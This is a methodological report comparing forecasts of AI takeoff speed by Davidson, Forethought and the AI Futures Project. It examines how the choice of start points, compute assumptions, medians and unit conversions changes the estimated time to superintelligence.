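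Davidson's start point is the hardest milestone to place. Coders at an AI company earn a tiny share of the world's pay, so AI could take over 20% of cognitive tasks long before it replaced all of those coders, or it could replace the coders first. We can't tell from the definitions whether Davidson's takeoff starts before the AI Futures Project's.

### How the start point changes the answer

People also use the same word for different starting points. In a footnote to *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra thinks forecasters who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to mean a mild version of it, which exaggerates how long they expect takeoff from AGI to radical superintelligence to last.

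Suppose two people both expect superintelligence in early 2032. One uses "AGI" to mean AI that can do most routine office work and expects it in early 2027. The other uses it to mean AI that matches professionals at everything and expects it in early 2030. The first person therefore forecasts a five-year takeoff from AGI to superintelligence and the second a two-year takeoff, although they may agree about what AI will be able to do in every year from 2027 to 2032.

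Davidson and Houlden faced the same choice when they defined ASARA. They considered start points ranging from AI that multiplies the cognitive labour in AI research by 10 to AI that multiplies it by 100,000. A low start point would fall within a slow build-up lasting perhaps several years. Their model holds compute fixed, so it would miss the contribution of growing compute during those years. A high start point would come after much of the explosion was over. They compromised on a multiplier of 900, equivalent to 30 times as many researchers thinking 30 times as fast.

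### Timing one model in several ways

The best way to see how a start or end point affects a forecast is to change only that point in the model. Davidson did this in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a post about his report. He gave one set of probabilities for AI going from 20% to 100% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy, and another for AI going from 20% to 100% of the tasks in AI research and development.

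| Length of takeoff | Tasks in the whole economy | Tasks in AI research and development |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% |

Davidson thus thinks a takeoff of under a year is less than half as likely when he times takeoff by AI research tasks. The median moves from three years to somewhere between three and ten, or about five and a half if we interpolate on a logarithmic scale. The choice of tasks matters about as much as the training requirement for AGI, which is one of the most important and uncertain inputs in the model. Lowering that requirement by five orders of magnitude raises his probability of a takeoff under one year from 25% to 40%.

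AI research is probably easier to automate than other work. Researchers have plenty of code to train AI on, rarely need AI to handle physical objects, and can use it themselves without persuading a customer or a regulator. Davidson's conservative guess is that when AI has automated 20% of the economy, it will also have automated 20% of AI research, which would make that research about 1.3 times as fast. His somewhat aggressive guess is 40%, which would make it about 1.8 times as fast. He gives about a 30% chance that the effect will be larger than that.

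Takeoff takes longer when measured by the automation of AI research than by the automation of the economy, almost entirely because the interval starts earlier. In the simulations behind Davidson's report, the median date for 20% automation is about 1.6 years earlier for AI research than for the economy, and the median date for 100% is only about five months earlier. Davidson changed both ends of the interval, but the comparison mainly tests the effect of changing the start point.

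The same simulations also time takeoff by economic growth:

| Interval, in years | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 100% of tasks in the whole economy | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| 20% to 100% of tasks in AI research and development | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.6 |
| World growth rising from 5% to 20% a year | 0.7 | 2.4 | 12.2 |

The growth interval is slightly shorter than the economy-wide task interval. The model leaves out most of the delay between AI being able to do work and businesses using it, so the closeness of the two intervals doesn't show that capability and growth are interchangeable. Davidson allows for that delay in his own judgement. If people succeed in aligning AGI, he weakly expects businesses to take about ten years to go from using AI for 20% of economic tasks to using it for more than 95%, compared with about three years for the corresponding change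 in what AI could do.

One forecaster therefore has four takeoff times that don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. They are less than one year from AGI to superintelligence, three years for the automation of all cognitive work, about five and a half years for the automation of AI research, and ten years for the adoption of AI.

Davidson's research interval ends when AI can do all of AI research, which is roughly where Forethought's model begins. The two mostly cover successive periods, so a forecaster could add their forecast times together but shouldn't use one to check the other.

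### Fixed and growing compute

Two models can give the same probability of a fast takeoff for incompatible reasons. In Davidson's model, takeoffs of under a year depend heavily on companies suddenly using a larger share of the world's chips to train AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland's AI 2027 forecast holds training compute fixed, so its fast takeoff comes from AIs doing the research that improves the software. If chip owners refused to sell to AI companies, most of Davidson's fastest takeoffs would disappear, but the AI 2027 forecast would stay the same.

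Adding compute growth matters most once software progress slows. Davidson and Houlden assume that compute used to supply half of all progress, so letting it grow at the old rate would add at least half a year of AI progress to every calendar year. In the first year of their median run, this would raise progress from 4.4 years to about 4.9, a small difference. But after the run has made five years of progress, the next year of progress takes more than 11 months, and compute growth would then add about half as much progress as software does.

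The AI Futures Project found the same pattern when it added compute growth to its own model. The model's results became "less binary", with lower chances of both very fast and very slow takeoffs. The project still thinks the model underestimates the chance of a takeoff in under ten years, because AI in the model doesn't speed up chip design, chip production or the rest of the economy.

Models also differ in their limits on software progress. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, GATE's default settings limit software to 10,000 times its present efficiency, which they consider far too low, while Davidson's default limit is 10¹² times. Forethought's limit is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above ASARA. An endpoint that required 9 orders of magnitude of software progress would therefore be impossible in GATE, possible in Davidson's model, and possible in only some of Forethought's runs.

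The pace of progress before takeoff differs too, mainly because the models date from different years. In 2023 Davidson expected effective compute to grow probably more than fivefold a year during takeoff, and possibly a hundredfold. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a later revision of his model, puts growth at about twelvefold a year even before AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks. Davidson's gap of 4 OOMs is about ten years of progress at the 2.5-fold annual growth his model started with, but only four years in Forethought's units. A reader who applied one model's "years of progress" to the other would therefore be wrong by a factor of 2.5.

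### Medians, odds and runs that never finish

In some simulations, software stops improving before AI reaches the endpoint. The median takeoff time may not show how common these runs are. Suppose a model has 100 runs, each of which either reaches the endpoint in one year or never does. The median is one year if 51 runs reach it and infinite if 49 do, even though the chance of reaching it within a year differs by only two percentage points.

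Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecast for the step from SIAR to ASI is about two months, but their 80% range extends from a few days to more than a century. In the AI Futures Project's newer model, results range from a takeoff of a few months between SAR and ASI to an intelligence explosion that fizzles out until more compute is available. The chance that takeoff finishes within one or three years describes such results better than a median.

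Davidson avoids the problem by counting only cases in which AGI arrives by 2100. In his simulations, AI reaches full automation by then 89% of the time. If we count the other 11% as takeoffs longer than all the rest, the median takeoff time rises from 2.9 years to about 3.5.

Combining medians can also mislead. Under Christiano's test, a slow takeoff needs a four-year doubling of world output before a one-year doubling. Davidson's year-by-year median growth rates suggest a takeoff that narrowly counts as fast, but applying the test to each simulation run separately gives a 74% probability of a slow takeoff.

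Stating every forecast as a probability removes one difference between them but can make them seem to agree when they don't. Davidson gives a 25% chance that takeoff lasts under a year and a 50% chance that it lasts under three. The AI Futures Model's probabilities for the same durations are 26% and 43%. But Davidson's interval ends when AI can do what professionals do, while the AI Futures Model's continues to something like 15 SD. If both forecasts were right, the whole period from Davidson's 20% mark to ASI would probably be longer than either interval.

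### The AI 2027 forecast with a newer model

The AI Futures Project has published a partial test of how much its own change of method matters. It ran the December 2025 model from SC, the old start point, to ASI and compared the results with those of the April forecast, using Lifland's inputs for both. The new model gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old median of about a year. The old model gives that 50%, by the definition of a median. (The new model's 38% of runs in which better research taste alone makes successive doublings faster is a separate result that happens to be the same number.)

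Someone who compared only the headline results would see a much bigger change, from a 50% chance of a takeoff within about a year to 26%. The comparison from SC lets us split the difference:

| Model and start point | Chance of reaching ASI within about a year |
|---|---|
| April model, from SC | 50% |
| December model, from SC | 38% |
| December model, from AC | 26% |

About half of the apparent slowdown comes from measuring takeoff from AC, an earlier milestone. This share is approximate because the old median wasn't exactly 12 months.

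The project attributes the other half mainly to its new method of estimating whether AI can keep speeding up its own improvement. That method makes takeoff slower, though growing compute partly offsets this. The project also changed its definition of ASI between April and December. The new definition lets AI miss 5% of remote jobs and no longer requires it to work 30 times as fast in 30 times as many copies. Both changes make ASI easier to reach. The new definition also compares AI with everyone who takes the SAT instead of with each profession, which could make ASI easier or harder to reach. If ASI became easier to reach overall, the 12 percentage points understate how much the new method slowed takeoff.

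The two forecasts still differ in one condition, the date when SC arrives. The April forecast assumes March 2027, while the 38% comes from runs with many different arrival dates. In the new model, an early SC tends to go with a fast takeoff, a pattern that Kokotajlo doubts. Doublings speed up at least as sharply as in the April model in 17% of all runs, but in 35% of the runs that reach SC in 2027. If the project had counted only the runs that reach SC in 2027, it would probably have found more than a 38% chance of matching the old median.

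### Forethought's comparison with AI 2027

Davidson and Houlden estimate that their model gives about a 20% chance to an explosion faster than AI 2027's median forecast. They explain the calculation in a footnote:

1. AI 2027's medians put SIAR eight months after SC, and ASI five months after SIAR.
2. An SC is roughly equivalent to ASARA.
3. A SIAR is about six years of AI progress above ASARA, according to Greenblatt's conversion between effective compute and rank.
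4. ASI is perhaps four more years of progress above a SIAR.
5. AI 2027 therefore has AI making ten years of progress in 13 months.

In their own simulations, AI makes at least ten years of progress within one year 18% of the time. They describe the comparison as very rough and tentative.

The fourth step has the least support, since it is a supposition with no calculation behind it. If ASI were two years of progress above a SIAR, AI 2027 would need eight years of progress in 13 months. I estimate the probability of that at about 25%, by interpolating between Davidson and Houlden's published probabilities for three and ten years. If ASI were eight years above a SIAR, AI 2027 would need 14 years of progress in 13 months, and Davidson and Houlden would put the probability of that below 18%.

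The comparison also slightly favours fast takeoffs, because the 18% is based on the fastest 12 months in each run, even if they follow a slow start, whereas AI 2027 measures takeoff time from SC.

The AI Futures Project objects to measuring improvements in parallel workers. Kokotajlo and Lifland had illustrated the underlying problem with chess, where Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, wouldn't play as well as the best programs even if he studied for billions of years. An AI that gained an ability of this kind would be worth more than any number of copies of its predecessor, so the improvement couldn't be expressed as a number of workers.

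Forethought's model accounts for new abilities by doubling r, the return on research effort, but Kokotajlo and Lifland think doubling is not enough. Their forecast implies an r of about 4, compared with Davidson's estimates of 2 in 2022 and 1.2 in 2025. These figures are not strictly in the same unit, because Kokotajlo and Lifland count doublings of how much AI speeds up research, and with Davidson and Houlden's median inputs, each of those takes more than three doublings of parallel workers. If doubling r is not enough, software progress would accelerate more than Forethought's model allows, and the 20% would be too low.

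### Turning human-only years into years of AI progress

Davidson and Houlden's footnote uses human rank to convert AI 2027's milestones into years of AI progress. Another way is to use Kokotajlo and Lifland's direct estimates of how long people alone would need for each step. The conversion below takes this second approach. It is this report's own arithmetic, and neither group has published or endorsed it.

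Kokotajlo and Lifland's medians are 4 human-only years from SC to SAR, 19 from SAR to SIAR and 95 from SIAR to ASI, which add up to 118. In Forethought's equations, a fixed human workforce with fixed compute improves software according to

S^b = 1 + b × g × t

S is the level of software compared with the start, t is the time in years, g is the initial growth rate and b is how fast ideas get harder to find. At Forethought's medians, b is 0.25, so each doubling of software makes further progress about 16% slower. Software initially doubles four times a year, which is a continuous growth rate of 4 × ln(2), or 2.77. After 118 years,

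S^0.25 = 1 + 0.25 × 2.77 × 118 ≈ 83,

so software has improved about 47 million-fold, or 25.5 doublings. Eight such doublings make one year of AI progress, since compute is fixed and software has to do all the work. The 118 human-only years are therefore worth about 3.2 years of AI progress. If ideas didn't get harder to find, they would be worth 59.

The table compares this with the method based on standard deviations, which used Greenblatt's rate of 1.2 SD per OOM and gave an estimate of 9.2 OOMs to reach ASI. One OOM of effective compute corresponds to about one year of AI progress.

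| Step | Human-only years | Years of AI progress, from human-only years | Years of AI progress, from SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 | 1.1 | 5.0 |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| Total | 118 | 3.2 | 9.2 |

The first step differs slightly between the two columns, because Greenblatt's starting AI is only 0.5 SD below the best researchers and an SC might be further away. The columns differ mostly above the level of the best human. On the SD route, every SD takes the same number of OOMs. On the human-only route, a step that takes people five times as long as the previous one adds hardly any more progress than that one did, because ideas have become so much harder to find.

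The total depends heavily on b. With the other inputs at their medians, setting r to 3.6, the top of Forethought's range, makes b about 0.08, and the 118 years then correspond to about 7 years of AI progress. Setting r to 0.4, the bottom of the range, makes b about 0.75, and the 118 years correspond to a little over 1 year.

Adding the medians is not strictly correct either. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the SC is already a SAR, and the 4 years apply only if it isn't. Also, when some steps could take far longer than expected, the median of the total usually differs from the sum of the medians. But even doubling the 118 years to 236 would add only about half a year of AI progress.

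AI 2027's speed-ups provide a rough check. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect an SC to make software research 5 times as fast as people alone would, and an ASI to make it 2,000 times as fast, a 400-fold increase. In Forethought's model, doubling the number of parallel workers makes research 2^0.3 times as fast, so a 400-fold increase takes about 29 doublings, or 3.6 years of AI progress. Forethought's range for that exponent gives about 1.8 to 7.2 years. The agreement with 3.2 years is mildly reassuring, but both results combine the same two groups' assumptions.

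Which forecast is faster depends on whether ASI requires 3 or 9 years of progress. In Forethought's median run, 3.2 years of progress take about eight months. If ASI requires only that much, AI 2027's median of 13 months is slower, and the chance of an explosion faster than AI 2027's is above 50% instead of about 20%. If ASI requires 9 or 10 years of progress, AI 2027's forecast is much faster, as Davidson and Houlden concluded.

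The lower figure probably understates what Kokotajlo and Lifland meant. They expect each doubling of research effort to produce more progress than Davidson and Houlden expect, so a human-only year should bring more progress in their forecast than in Forethought's equations. If we use their r of 4 instead of 1.2 and ignore the difference in units, the 118 years equal nearly 8 years of AI progress, close to the 9.2 from the SD route. Much of the apparent disagreement about how far away ASI is would then be a disagreement about how much progress research effort produces.
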